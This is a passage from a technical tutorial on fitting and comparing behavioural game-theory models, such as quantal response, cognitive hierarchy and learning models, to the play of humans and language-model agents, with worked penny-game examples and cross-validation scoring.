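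Finding the best λ means repeating this for many values and keeping the one with the highest log-likelihood. A second, much larger λ also gives 0.80 at X = 9, which matters for the later robustness checks. The notebook *Doing statistical game theory* analyses Ochs's matching-pennies data with the free software package Gambit.

A common shortcut is to assume that the agent expects the opponent to play at its recorded frequencies. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, estimate their equilibrium models this way. If Column had played Left 44 times in 100, Row's equation would give λ = ln 4/(4.4 − 1) = 0.408 directly. With learned agents, the shortcut also makes it possible to test how Row responds without assuming that Column plays a quantal response too.

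### Noise and limited reasoning together

Quantal cognitive hierarchy adds noisy choice to the Poisson hierarchy. A level-m player responds quantally, with precision λ, to the mixture of levels 0 to m − 1. The prediction is an average over the levels, weighted by their shares. With Poisson shares, the model has two parameters, λ and τ.

Wright and Leyton-Brown arrived at this model by examining an older one, quantal level-k, which has five parameters. One of these is how precise level-2 players believe level-1 players to be. Its fitted value was 0.05, although level-1 players' own precision was 0.16. Level-2 players may have been responding to a mixture of level-1 and random players, which the older model could imitate only by making level-1 players seem noisier than they were. The new model includes the mixture directly, and it predicted held-out data better than quantal level-k while using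 only two parameters.

They suggest λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12 as starting values for people. At X = 9 in the penny game, these values predict Up 63% of the time if a point is worth one cent and 84% of the time if it is worth ten cents.

Noisy introspection makes deeper reasoning noisier instead of cutting it off at some level. In the original version, from *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004), a player responds with precision λ₀ to an imagined opponent, who responds with precision λ₀/t to an imagined version of the player, who responds with precision λ₀/t², and so on. When t is above 1, the deepest layers are practically uniform, so it doesn't matter where the calculation starts. With t = 2 and λ₀ = 0.353 at X = 9, the imagined Row two layers down has precision 0.088 and plays Up 59% of the time. The imagined Column one layer down has precision 0.177 and plays Left 49% of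 the time. The actual Row then plays Up 80% of the time.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang's version keeps the precision constant up to a player's level and sets it to zero beyond that. It becomes level-k if the noise is removed, and QRE if everyone has unlimited levels and the calculation converges. The calculation never converges in the penny game without noise, because the best replies keep cycling.

An experiment by Goeree and colleagues shows why it matters whether players expect noise in others' choices. Each player chose one of ten boxes, numbered 11 to 20, and received that number of points, plus 20 more if the box was immediately to the left of the other player's. In one version, the boxes ran from 19 down to 11, followed by 20. If the other player takes 20, the best reply is 11, for a total of 31. But only 27% of choices in this version were 20, so 11 earned an average of about 16, less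 than the guaranteed 19 or 20 points from choosing those boxes. Many people chose 19, which level-k counts as nine steps of reasoning. A player who expects others to be unpredictable can choose 19 with much less reasoning, because it gives up only one point compared with 20 and might earn the bonus. The researchers fitted four models to the standard version and used them to predict play in five others. The models in which players expect noise predicted best.

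### Agents with other aims

So far, every player has cared only about its own points. To model another aim, one replaces the payoff with a utility and leaves the rest of the model as it is. A simple choice is

utility = own payoff + w × the other player's payoff

where w is positive for an agent that cares about the other player, negative for a spiteful one and zero for a selfish one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 10 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 + 8w, while defecting is worth 10. An agent with w above 1/4 therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. In the penny game's QRE, adding w((X + 1)p − 1) inside the bracket of Column's equation does the same job for Column.

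The analyst now has to estimate w and λ together, but choices in some games can't separate them. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Utility is then (1 − w) times one's own payoff, plus a constant, so a selfish agent (w = 0) with λ = 0.5 behaves exactly like an agent with w = 0.5 and λ = 1. To tell them apart, the analyst needs games in which both players can gain or lose together.

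Chui and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating how much people value a good. Behaviour depended on λ times that value, so they had to include payments of known size to fix the scale. Without these payments, estimates were off by up to a factor of ten.

They also found that a poor model of choice distorts estimates of what players want. Participants saw ordinary payoffs, which the researchers later split into units of a good and a payment, using a value for the good that was hidden from the models. When the true value was 5, the estimate based on Nash equilibrium was off by ten times that value on average. The average error was 14% for QRE and 6% for quantal cognitive hierarchy with a payoff-sensitive level 0. An analyst who assumes flawless play may mistake noise in an agent's choices for strange preferences.

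### Neural networks as a benchmark

A neural network can predict play without any theory of how the agent thinks. It takes the payoffs as input and returns a probability for each move. Training adjusts its weights to raise the log-likelihood of the recorded moves. Even a tiny network, with the penny game's eight payoffs as inputs, 16 intermediate units and one output, has 161 parameters, while QRE has only one.

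A neural network is useful in a comparison mainly because it shows how much there is to predict. If a well-trained network hardly beats QRE on held-out games, QRE has probably captured most of what the payoffs can explain. A large gap suggests that the agent follows some pattern that the theories don't capture. The comparison works only if the network is trained on enough games. A network trained on X = 4 and X = 9 can match both frequencies perfectly and still predict almost anything at X = 6. It may also treat a game with its rows swapped as a new one, unless the analyst trains it on reordered copies.

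A language model can also be a flexible predictor. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of reasoning and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched human play in the 11–20 game. They then used this mixture to predict how 4,500 people played 1,500 new games, sampled from a set of 883,320. In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.48 times the probability that a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium did.

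They also explain how such flexibility goes wrong. The instruction "offer between $6 and $9" might perfectly reproduce how people share $20, and would pass a test on held-out data from other people sharing $20. But it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share, so data from a different game would expose the failure.

### From X = 9 to X = 4

In the table below, each model with a parameter uses the value at which it predicts an 80% chance of Up when X = 9, and keeps that value for its other predictions.

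| Model | Setting | Up, X = 9 | Up, X = 4 | Left, X = 9 | Left, X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash equilibrium | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy level 1 | ε = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | τ = 0.916 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Level 0 drawn to its largest payoff | weight 6/7 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
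| Logit response to a coin-flipper | λ = 0.347 | 0.80 | 0.627 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy introspection, t = 2 | λ₀ = 0.353 | 0.80 | 0.628 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| QRE | λ = 0.409 | 0.80 | 0.636 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Noisy level 1 and QRE fit Row's play at X = 9 equally well because the two models agree on the probability of each recorded move. At X = 4, their predictions differ by 16 percentage points. The last three models make nearly identical predictions for Row at both prizes. Column's moves help a little in telling the models apart, but by the formula used earlier to choose games, it would still take about 400 of them at X = 9 for QRE to build a lead of 3 over a model in which Column flips a coin.

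The table omits quantal cognitive hierarchy because one frequency can't determine the model's two parameters, λ and τ. Many pairs of values give 0.80 at X = 9, but their predictions for X = 4 range from about 0.63 to 0.80.

### What the models cannot produce

Uniform play predicts the same choice probabilities whatever the payoffs, and equilibrium predicts that Row chooses each move half the time, whatever X is. Noisy level 1's prediction depends on which move is better but not on how much better it is, so it is the same for every X above 1. The Poisson hierarchy's prediction changes only when a new prize changes some level's best reply. A logit responder can't favour one of two equally good moves, or choose the worse move more often than the better one, given what it expects the other player to do, so it can't reproduce a habit of picking the first option listed.

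Logit QRE also limits how often Row can choose Up if both players share one λ. As λ grows, Row at first chooses Up more often, but Column increasingly responds with Right, and Row's probability of choosing Up eventually falls back towards one half. That probability can't exceed about 90% at X = 9 or 73% at X = 4. At X = 7 the limit is about 85%, but the reasoning language models in Foster's version of that game chose Up at least 95% of the time. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that a shared λ also failed to fit human play in asymmetric two-by-two games, and proposed giving each player its own.

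Every such freedom makes the model harder to refute. In its general form, QRE adds a random error to each move's expected payoff, and the player picks the move with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the analyst may choose the distribution freely, some QRE matches any behaviour in any game, as long as every move has a positive probability. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent of one another.

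Suppose Row plays Up only 10% of the time at X = 9 while Column plays Left half the time. Up earns 4.5 on average and Down 0.5, so Row seems to be choosing badly. But if Down has an error of +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and Up has no error, then Down's total is 5.5 nine times out of ten. Row therefore picks Down 90% of the time, as observed. A similar error on Right makes Column's play fit as well. A perfect fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the analyst has restricted the errors beforehand, and more rounds of the same game don't change this.

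Part of the reply is that even mild restrictions rule out a lot. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replaces the logit formula with four general conditions on noisy choice, including that better moves are more likely than worse ones. It shows that these conditions still restrict the data strongly in an asymmetric matching-pennies game. The same is true of the penny game. If Row played Up less than half the time, Left would be Column's better move, so Column would play it more than half the time. Up would then be Row's better move, so Row would have to play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So p must be above 1/2, and q must therefore be between 1/(X + 1) and 1/2. At X = 9 these limits exclude 80% of all possible pairs of p and q, including the example with Up at 10%.

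The other part is to require the errors to have the same distribution in related games, a kind of test that Haile and colleagues recommend. A higher X makes Up more attractive whatever Column does. Column responds by playing Right more often, which reduces the rise in Up but can't reverse it. With the same errors in both games, Row must therefore play Up more often at X = 9 than at X = 4, and seeing the opposite would count against every QRE that meets the four conditions. If the games also share a logit λ, a probability of 0.80 for Up at X = 9 implies 0.636 at X = 4. QRE can fail such tests. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed errors in a matching-pennies game and could fit the data only after adding risk aversion. But a failure counts against QRE itself only if the errors do have the same distribution in both games, which may not be true of an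 agent that receives a different prompt or further training between them.

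## Candidate models for repeated play

An agent that plays many rounds against the same opponent can base each move on what has already happened. A behavioural model of such play has an internal state, a set of numbers summarising the history. A choice rule turns the state into move probabilities, and an update rule changes the state after each round. The models for a single decision are the special case in which the state never changes.

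A model predicts round 5 from the recorded moves and payoffs of rounds 1 to 4, even if it gave those moves low probabilities. Its state should reset to the starting values whenever the agent's memory resets, such as at the start of a new conversation. For example, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* resets the models' beliefs each time the opponent changes in its rock-paper-scissors part.

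### Learning from payoffs or from the opponent's moves

Value learning keeps a value V for each move and shifts the value of the move just played towards the payoff it earned:

V(move) ← V(move) + η × (payoff − V(move))

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. The choice rule is the logit formula with these values in place of expected payoffs, so Row plays Up with probability σ(λ(V(Up) − V(Down))). This model uses neither the opponent's moves nor the payoff table.

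Fictitious play estimates how often the opponent makes each move and responds to that estimate. In the penny game, Row's estimate q of the chance of Left changes by

q ← q + η × (c − q)

where c is 1 if Column just played Left and 0 if it played Right. Row then plays Up with probability σ(λ((X + 1)q − 1)). This is Row's equation from QRE, except that q now comes from Column's past moves.

The following example uses X = 4, η = 0.5 and λ = 1. Row plays Down twice, while Column plays Right and then Left.

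| | Before round 1 | After round 1 (Row earns 1) | After round 2 (Row earns 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: value of Up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value learning: value of Down | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Value learning: chance of Up next | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Fictitious play: estimated chance of Left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Fictitious play: chance of Up next | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

After round 2, value learning still favours Down, because Down has earned something and Up has never been tried, but fictitious play strongly favours Up, because Column has just played Left and Up would have earned 4 against Left.

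Suppose Row now plays Up. Fictitious play gave this move about twice the probability that value learning did, but its log-likelihood over the three moves is still worse, at −2.64 against −1.99. Most of the difference comes from round 1, where fictitious play's starting estimate of 0.5 made Up likely and Row played Down. Starting values can decide the ranking in short matches, so an analyst should fit them or try several.

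The learning rate also determines how much weight the model gives to older rounds. With η = 0.5, the latest round has a weight of one half, the round before it a quarter, and so on. The language models in *Assessing mentalization* saw only the latest ten rounds. Rounds older than that would have a combined weight of 0.1% at η = 0.5 but 35% at η = 0.1, so a fitted rate as low as 0.1 would give substantial weight to rounds that the language models could not see.

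Any learning model should also beat a baseline without learning. The same researchers used a baseline in which each player chooses each move with a constant probability, fitted to that player's record. They call it a mixed-equilibrium model, although the fitted probabilities need not be the equilibrium ones.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two kinds of learning in experience-weighted attraction, or EWA. Each move j has an attraction A, which the model updates for every move after every round:

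N(t) = (1 − κ)φN(t − 1) + 1

A_j(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_j(t − 1) + w_j π_j(t)] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is the payoff that move j earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight w_j is 1 for the move the agent played and δ for the others. N measures accumulated experience, and φ sets how much of the past carries over from one round to the next. The attractions then go into the logit formula.

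To recover the simpler models, set κ = 0 and start N at 1/(1 − φ), where it then stays. The update becomes

A_j(t) = φA_j(t − 1) + (1 − φ)w_j π_j(t)

If δ = 1, each move's attraction is a weighted average of what it would have earned against the opponent's past moves. This average equals the move's expected payoff under fictitious play's estimate with η = 1 − φ. In the example, the attractions of Up and Down start at 2 and 0.5, change to 1 and 0.75 after round 1, and reach 2.5 and 0.375 after round 2. The differences after the two rounds, 0.25 and 2.125, give probabilities of 0.56 and 0.89, the same as in the table.

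If δ = 0, only the move played is credited with a payoff, and its attraction changes exactly as in value learning. The other attractions shrink towards zero, whereas in the simple version above they do not change. This makes no difference in the example, because Up starts at zero and Row never plays it. With δ = 0.5 and attractions starting at zero, Row would play Up in round 3 with probability 0.68.

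The parameter κ controls whether attractions are averages or running totals. At κ = 1, N is always 1 and payoffs accumulate, so the gap between two moves' attractions can keep growing and the agent's choices can become more predictable over a match. An analyst should fix δ at 0 for an agent that sees only its own payoffs, because it has no information about what another move would have earned.

Fitting all these parameters to short records is difficult. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a self-tuning version in which only λ needs fitting. It sets δ to 1 for moves that would have earned at least the payoff the agent received and to 0 for the rest. It also lowers φ when the opponent makes an unusual move. If Column plays Left nine times and then Right, the frequencies of Left and Right are 0.9 and 0.1 over all ten rounds, but 0 and 1 in the latest round. The squared differences add up to 1.62,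 and φ is 1 minus half of that, or 0.19, so earlier experience loses most of its weight. If Column had played Left a tenth time, φ would have been 1.

EWA still misses patterns in the order of moves. If Column alternates between Left and Right, fictitious play with η = 0.5 soon expects Left with probability 2/3 before every Right and 1/3 before every Left. Wang and colleagues address this by keeping separate attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds, plus a second set from the opponent's point of view to predict its next move. Rock-paper-scissors has 81 such histories, so a 300-round match visits each fewer than four times on average. The model can represent many more patterns than plain EWA, but it has little data for learning each one.

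### Opponents who learn too

Fictitious play treats the opponent's behaviour as something to estimate, unaffected by the agent's own moves. Influence play adds that effect. If Row plays Up, Column may come to expect more Ups and therefore play Right more often. Applied to the penny game, the update is

q ← q + η(c − q) − μ(a − p̃)

where a is 1 if Row just played Up and 0 if it played Down, and p̃ is the probability of Up that Column seems to expect. The weight μ sets how strongly Row believes that its own move influences Column. When μ = 0, the model is fictitious play. In a game where the agent's move makes the opponent's move more attractive, the last term has a plus sign.

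Row can't observe what Column expects, so the model infers it from Row's estimate of Column's play. If Column chooses by the logit rule with the same precision λ, then p̃ = 1/2 − ln(q/(1 − q))/(2λ). In the earlier example, q starts at 0.5, so p̃ = 0.5. Row then plays Down and Column plays Right. Fictitious play lowers q to 0.25, but influence play with μ = 0.2 lowers it only to 0.35, because Column expected Down with a probability of only 0.5 and should lean a little towards Left after seeing it. The chance of Up in round 2 is therefore 0.68 under influence play, compared with 0.56 under fictitious play.

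*Assessing mentalization* uses influence play in the inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. An employee who has just worked may expect fewer inspections and so shirk.

In other models, such as CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), the agent infers its opponent's level of reasoning during the match. A level-0 player in CHASE tends to repeat the moves it has played often, and a level-1 player predicts those moves and responds to them, as in fictitious play. From level 2 upwards, the agent is unsure which lower level it faces, so it keeps a probability for each and updates it by how well that level predicted the opponent's latest move.

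Suppose a level-2 Row at X = 4 thinks Column is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1. A level-0 Column would repeat its habit and play Left with probability 0.7. A level-1 Column would respond to Row's frequent Ups and play Left with probability 0.1. Row's forecast for Left is the average, 0.4. Column then plays Right, which had probability 0.3 under level 0 and 0.9 under level 1. The probability of level 1 rises to 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75, and the forecast falls to 0.25. If the two levels' predictions stay the same, a second Right raises the probability of level 1 to 0.9 and lowers the forecast to 0.16. Up is the better move only when Left has probability above 0.2, so Row now has reason to switch to Down.

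CHASE has five parameters: learning speed, noise, sensitivity to evidence about the opponent's level, aversion to losses, and the agent's maximum depth. The Theory-of-Mind-k model (ToMk) has three: a learning rate, a precision and a maximum depth. Like CHASE, it simulates opponents of different depths, but it weights their predictions by a simpler confidence score instead of applying the rules of probability. Its level-0 player responds to how often the opponent has played each move, rather than repeating its own moves as CHASE's does, so "level 1" means different things in the two models.

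An inferred level is often uncertain. When applied to the rock-paper-scissors records of humans and language models, CHASE assigned no opponent level a probability above one half in 45% of rounds.

### Fixed strategies as a mixture

An agent can respond to history without learning anything. Four simple strategies are standard candidates for the Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after a high payoff and switches after a low one, so it cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise.

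Each strategy predicts one move per round with certainty, so the analyst adds a probability ε that the agent makes the other move by mistake. If a match has n rounds and the agent departs from strategy s in e of them, the probability of its moves under s is ε^e(1 − ε)^(n − e). An agent may also use different strategies in different matches. A mixture model therefore gives each strategy a share, and the probability of a match is the average of its probabilities under each strategy, weighted by these shares.

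To estimate the shares, the analyst can start with equal shares and calculate, for each match, the probability of each strategy given the moves. Averaging these probabilities over all matches gives new shares, and the average number of departures, weighted by the same probabilities, gives a new ε. The analyst repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. The likelihood is then at a peak, but possibly only a local one, so it helps to try several starting points.

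In a hypothetical ten-round match, the partner defects in round 1 and cooperates afterwards. The agent cooperates once and then defects nine times, much as GPT-4 responded to a single defection in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. Always-defect mispredicts one round, tit-for-tat eight and always-cooperate nine. Win-stay lose-shift, if it starts by cooperating, predicts every round correctly. It switches to defection after the partner defects, then keeps defecting because this earns a high payoff against a cooperator. If each strategy has an error rate of ε = 0.05 per round and the four have equal prior shares, the probability that the agent is playing win-stay lose-shift is 95%.

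But this depends on which strategies the analyst listed. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good, also predicts all ten moves. If the analyst adds it with equal prior probability, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger each have a probability of 49%. The analyst can tell them apart only if the partner defects again. After a round in which both players defect, win-stay lose-shift goes back to cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting.

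### Training a classifier to recognise strategies

Another approach is to generate artificial play from known strategies, train a classifier to tell them apart, and apply it to the agent. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this with records from FAIRGAME, a software framework that runs games between language models in several languages. Their artificial players followed the four standard strategies and either made no mistakes or made them in 5% of rounds. For each round, the classifier received the agent's move and the outcome of the previous round. The best classifier was a recurrent neural network, which processes the rounds in order, and it correctly identified the strategies of about 94% of the artificial players that made mistakes.

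That accuracy applies only to players who follow one of the four strategies. The classifier's probabilities for the four add up to 1 even when none of them describes the play. Huynh and colleagues therefore analysed only matches in which one strategy had a probability above 0.9, and argued that these matches align closely with the standard strategies. But a strategy can have a high probability and still fit badly, because the probability measures only how much better it fits than the other three.

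If an agent repeats the cycle cooperate, defect, defect for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, it departs from always-defect in four rounds and from each of the other three strategies in six. With ε = 0.05, each extra departure makes a strategy 19 times less probable, so always-defect is 361 times as probable as each of the others. Even an ideal classifier trained on play from these four strategies would assign 99% probability to always-defect, although the agent cooperates in 40% of rounds. Yet a model that chooses each move by a coin flip gives these ten moves about 200 times the probability that always-defect does.

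Comparing the mixture model's log-likelihood with that of coin-flipping or any other candidate can reveal this error. Setting the model's ε to 0.4, the value at which always-defect fits this match best, also lowers the probability of always-defect among the four strategies to 43%. A classifier needs a similar safeguard, such as a class for random players or a separate check that the winning strategy predicts the moves well.

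A classifier's confidence can also be low because several strategies fit the same play. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift perfectly, so an ideal classifier would give each a probability of one third. Huynh and colleagues dealt with such overlaps by adding rules that label a match with every strategy consistent with it. A match like this then counts towards several strategies, so the resulting percentages are shares of labels rather than of matches. Confidence may also be low because the play fits no class. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves out possible hybrid strategies.

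For these four strategies, the probability of each move is easy to write down, so the mixture model does the same job as a classifier, without any training. A classifier is more useful when someone can simulate a strategy but can't easily calculate the probabilities of its moves.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network learns its update rule from the data, unlike the earlier models, whose rules are written by hand. After each round, it combines its previous state with the latest moves and payoff to produce a new state, from which it calculates the probability of each possible next move.

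Wang and colleagues used gated recurrent units, a type of network that learns how much of its old state to keep. Their networks had only 8 or 16 units per layer, but even a single layer of 16 units that takes seven inputs and predicts three moves has about 1,200 parameters. They chose the network's size and learning rate using only the training games, and stopped training early to limit overfitting. As with single decisions, such a network is mainly useful for showing how much of the play is predictable. Its state is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the analyst can't tell from a good fit what the agent is responding to.

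### Searching over short programs

Program search aims to find a model that is as flexible as a neural network but that people can read. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The search began with a program that gave rock, paper and scissors equal probabilities. At each step, the language model received an existing program, along with several earlier ones and their scores, and proposed changes to it. An ordinary fitting procedure then set the new program's parameters, of which there could be at most ten.

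The score had two parts. One was the likelihood on training games that the program's parameters had not been fitted to. The other was Halstead effort, a measure of how hard a piece of code is to understand. Its formula is

effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

where N₁ and N₂ count all the operators and operands in the code, and n₁ and n₂ count the distinct ones. Operators are symbols such as plus signs, and operands are the quantities they act on. The fictitious-play update, q = q + η(c − q), has four operators, all different, and five operands, three of them different. Its effort is about 84 if one counts the equals sign and the implied multiplication but ignores the brackets. The influence-play update scores about 133. Its extra term therefore has to improve the predictions to justify the added complexity.

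The search keeps every program for which no other program is at least as good on both fit and simplicity and better on one. These programs form the Pareto frontier, and finding them doesn't require a fixed weighting of fit against simplicity. From the frontier, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program whose normalised likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. In rock-paper-scissors, the programs they picked combined value learning with predictions of the opponent's next move.

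Wang and colleagues chose the winning program using scores on the evaluation games, which they had kept out of the search, so its score on those games is probably slightly too good. A strict test would need a third set of games. In their published prompt, they also asked the language model for models of human behaviour, which may have steered the search away from habits found only in machines.

Xie, Yu and colleagues tested AutoBM on human data in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*. AutoBM searches over written descriptions of models instead of code. Each description lists the terms of a formula, the reason for including each term, and the parameters with their permitted ranges. One language model turns the description into code, and a fitting procedure sets the parameters. Another language model examines the errors on validation data and writes a short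 assessment of which terms help. In each of 20 rounds, the system creates five models by recombining useful terms and five by trying new ideas, then discards the weakest.

For human rock-paper-scissors, the formula it found adds up three influences on each move: a tendency to repeat recent moves, a penalty for repeating a move too often, and a preference for moves that recently won. The formula's normalised likelihood was 0.342, only slightly above the 0.333 for uniform play.

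AutoBM selects models by validation loss alone. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it sets no explicit limit on complexity and suggest scoring accuracy and simplicity together. Counting only fitted parameters would understate a model's complexity. AutoBM's formula for bids in an auction has six fitted parameters but also contains constants set by the language model, such as weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two kinds of price information. The search can keep or discard such constants according to how well they fit the data, so they act as additional parameters.

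Trying many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. If 200 equally good models had independent errors in their validation scores, the best score would be about 2.7 standard deviations too high on average. Models tested on the same data share much of their error, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In the ultimatum game, Xie and colleagues set aside 15% of the data for a final test after the search. This test is even more important for a model found by search than for a handwritten one, because the search has used the validation data hundreds of times.

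## Scoring the models on held-out play

To compare behavioural models by cross-validation, an analyst divides the recorded play into parts, called folds, and sets one aside. The analyst fits each model's parameters by maximising the log-likelihood of the moves in the other folds, then scores the model by the log-likelihood it assigns to the moves in the fold set aside. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been set aside once, refitting every model from scratch each time, and adds up each model's scores. Every move is therefore scored using parameters that were fitted without it.

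Wang and colleagues used two folds, so each fit used half of the play. Ten folds leave nine tenths for fitting but need five times as many fits. Making every observation its own fold is slow unless one approximates the scores from a single Bayesian fit. The total scores depend a little on how the observations are divided, so analysts often repeat the procedure with new random divisions and average the results. They then compare the difference in score between each pair of models with its standard error.

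### The split decides what the score means

A held-out score measures how well a model predicts data left out of training, and the analyst decides how those data differ from the training data when choosing the split.

| What goes into the test fold | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Single moves, drawn at random | Filling gaps in matches already seen |
| The later rounds of each match | Forecasting the rest of a match under way |
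| Whole matches | Forecasting a new match in the same game against the same opponents |
| All matches against one opponent | Forecasting play against a new opponent |
| All play of one game | Forecasting play in a new game |
| All play by one version of the agent | Forecasting another version or another training run |

The choice of what to hold out can determine whether a comparison finds any difference between the models. If an analyst has only the invented record at X = 9 and holds out single moves, noisy level 1 and QRE tie because both can match the share of Ups in the training moves.

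Manning and Horton fitted a mixture of instructions to a set of training games, then used it unchanged to predict how people played 20 held-out games. These were more complicated, two-stage games from an experiment published in 2002. In 31 of the 40 decisions, agents given the instructions came closer to human play than GPT-4o did without them. This supports the claim that the instructions can improve predictions for new games related to the training games.

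### Ten datasets of human play

Few studies had compared behavioural models on held-out play before Wright and Leyton-Brown's work. They checked all 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the main models and found 24 relevant studies. Only three compared how well more than one of the models predicted new play. Most of the others measured how well a model fitted the data used to set its parameters.

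Their own comparison covered QRE, level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection, quantal level-k, and Nash equilibrium with random errors. The pooled data contained 13,863 choices. They divided the data into ten folds, keeping all the choices from a game together and spreading the games from each of the ten source datasets evenly across the folds. They did this with ten different random divisions, so they fitted each model 100 times. An earlier version had divided the data by single choices, and they switched to whole games because this protects better against overfitting. The same person could still appear in both training and test data by playing several games, so the results measure how well the models predict play in new games, not play by new people.

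Quantal level-k, which combines noisy choice with limited reasoning, predicted the pooled data best. Among the models with only one of these features, QRE and noisy introspection did significantly better than level-k and the Poisson hierarchy in five datasets and significantly worse in five others, including the pooled data. Equilibrium with errors did worse than every behavioural model in all but two datasets. Even when Wright and Leyton-Brown chose the equilibrium that best fitted the test data, it did significantly worse than quantal level-k in all but four datasets.

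They then tried 29 variations on quantal level-k. The table gives the scores of three of them. Each score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the test data were under the model than under uniform play.

| Model | Parameters | Score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k, original form | 5 | 108.66 ± 0.56 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels | 2 | 110.48 ± 0.25 |
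| Best-scoring variation, with levels up to 3 | 7 | 113.48 ± 1.46 |

These ratios are so large because they multiply over many moves. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a score as an average over test folds, each with about 1,386 moves. The original quantal level-k model therefore gave a typical move about 1.20 times the probability that uniform play did. The two-parameter model improved on the original by only 0.3% per move, but this made a whole fold about 66 times more probable. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended the two-parameter model because its score varied little between divisions of the data and its parameters are easier to interpret.

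A model's fit to the training data was a poor guide to its performance on the test data. Within a dataset, a model's training and test ranks matched only 45% of the time and differed by 1.5 places on average. One variation with eight parameters ranked fifth on the training data but fourteenth on the test data.

Neural networks have since become the best predictors of this kind of play. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) describe GameNet as the state of the art. GameNet uses a network to produce level-0 behaviour and adds further layers for strategic reasoning. They proved that GameNet's level-0 part could itself reason strategically, so they built a replacement that provably cannot. The replacement predicted much worse than GameNet on its own, but was statistically indistinguishable from it once higher levels were added. A model therefore needs strategic reasoning to predict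 these data well, but that reasoning need not be in level 0.

### The penny game at X = 4

We now score three of the candidate models on the invented record. The training data are the 100 moves at X = 9, where Row played Up 80 times, and the test data are the 100 moves at X = 4, where Row played Up 66 times. A model that gives Up probability p scores 66 ln p + 34 ln(1 − p).

| Model | Fitted at X = 9 | Predicted chance of Up at X = 4 | Log-likelihood at X = 4 |
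|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 0.500 | −69.3 |
| Noisy level 1 | ε = 0.4 | 0.800 | −69.4 |
| QRE | λ = 0.409 | 0.636 | −64.2 |
| Best constant, chosen afterwards | not a forecast | 0.660 | −64.1 |

No model that assigns the same probability to Up in every round can score above −64.1, and QRE almost reaches this limit. Noisy level 1 does no better than equilibrium, which has no fitted parameters.

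QRE leads noisy level 1 by 5.2. To judge whether this lead could be luck, we compare the two models' scores on each move. QRE loses 0.23 whenever Row plays Up, because noisy level 1 gave Up a higher probability, and gains 0.60 whenever Row plays Down. Over 66 Ups and 34 Downs, it loses 15.2 and gains 20.4. The per-move differences have a standard deviation of 0.39. If the moves are independent, the standard error of their sum is 0.39 × √100, or about 3.9, so the lead is only 1.3 standard errors. If Row had played Up 73 times instead of 66, noisy level 1 would have been slightly ahead.

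So 100 moves are too few to settle the comparison. The lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, but its standard error grows only with the square root, so at the same rates the lead would reach two standard errors after about 230 moves. The lead over equilibrium is about the same size, at 5.1, but its standard error is only 2.6.

The standard error should be calculated from the differences rather than from each model's total. The totals for QRE and noisy level 1 have standard errors of 2.6 and 6.6. Treating them as independent would give 7.1 for the difference, nearly twice the correct figure, because it ignores that both models predict Ups better than Downs.

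The figure of 3.9 also treats the fitted parameters as fixed, although they come from only 100 moves. If Row had played Up 76 times at X = 9, one standard deviation fewer, the lead at X = 4 would have been 2.0. With 84 Ups, it would have been 9.7. The standard error therefore measures how reliably these two fitted models differ at X = 4, but it understates the uncertainty about which theory would win if someone collected both sets of data again.

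To complete the cross-validation, we fit the models at X = 4 and test them at X = 9. Noisy level 1 now predicts 66% Up and scores −54.8. QRE, with the smaller of the two λ values that fit, predicts 83% and scores −50.4, while equilibrium scores −69.3 again. Across both folds, QRE leads noisy level 1 by 9.6. We can't combine the two standard errors as if the folds were independent, because we use each game's moves to test the models in one fold and to fit them in the other.

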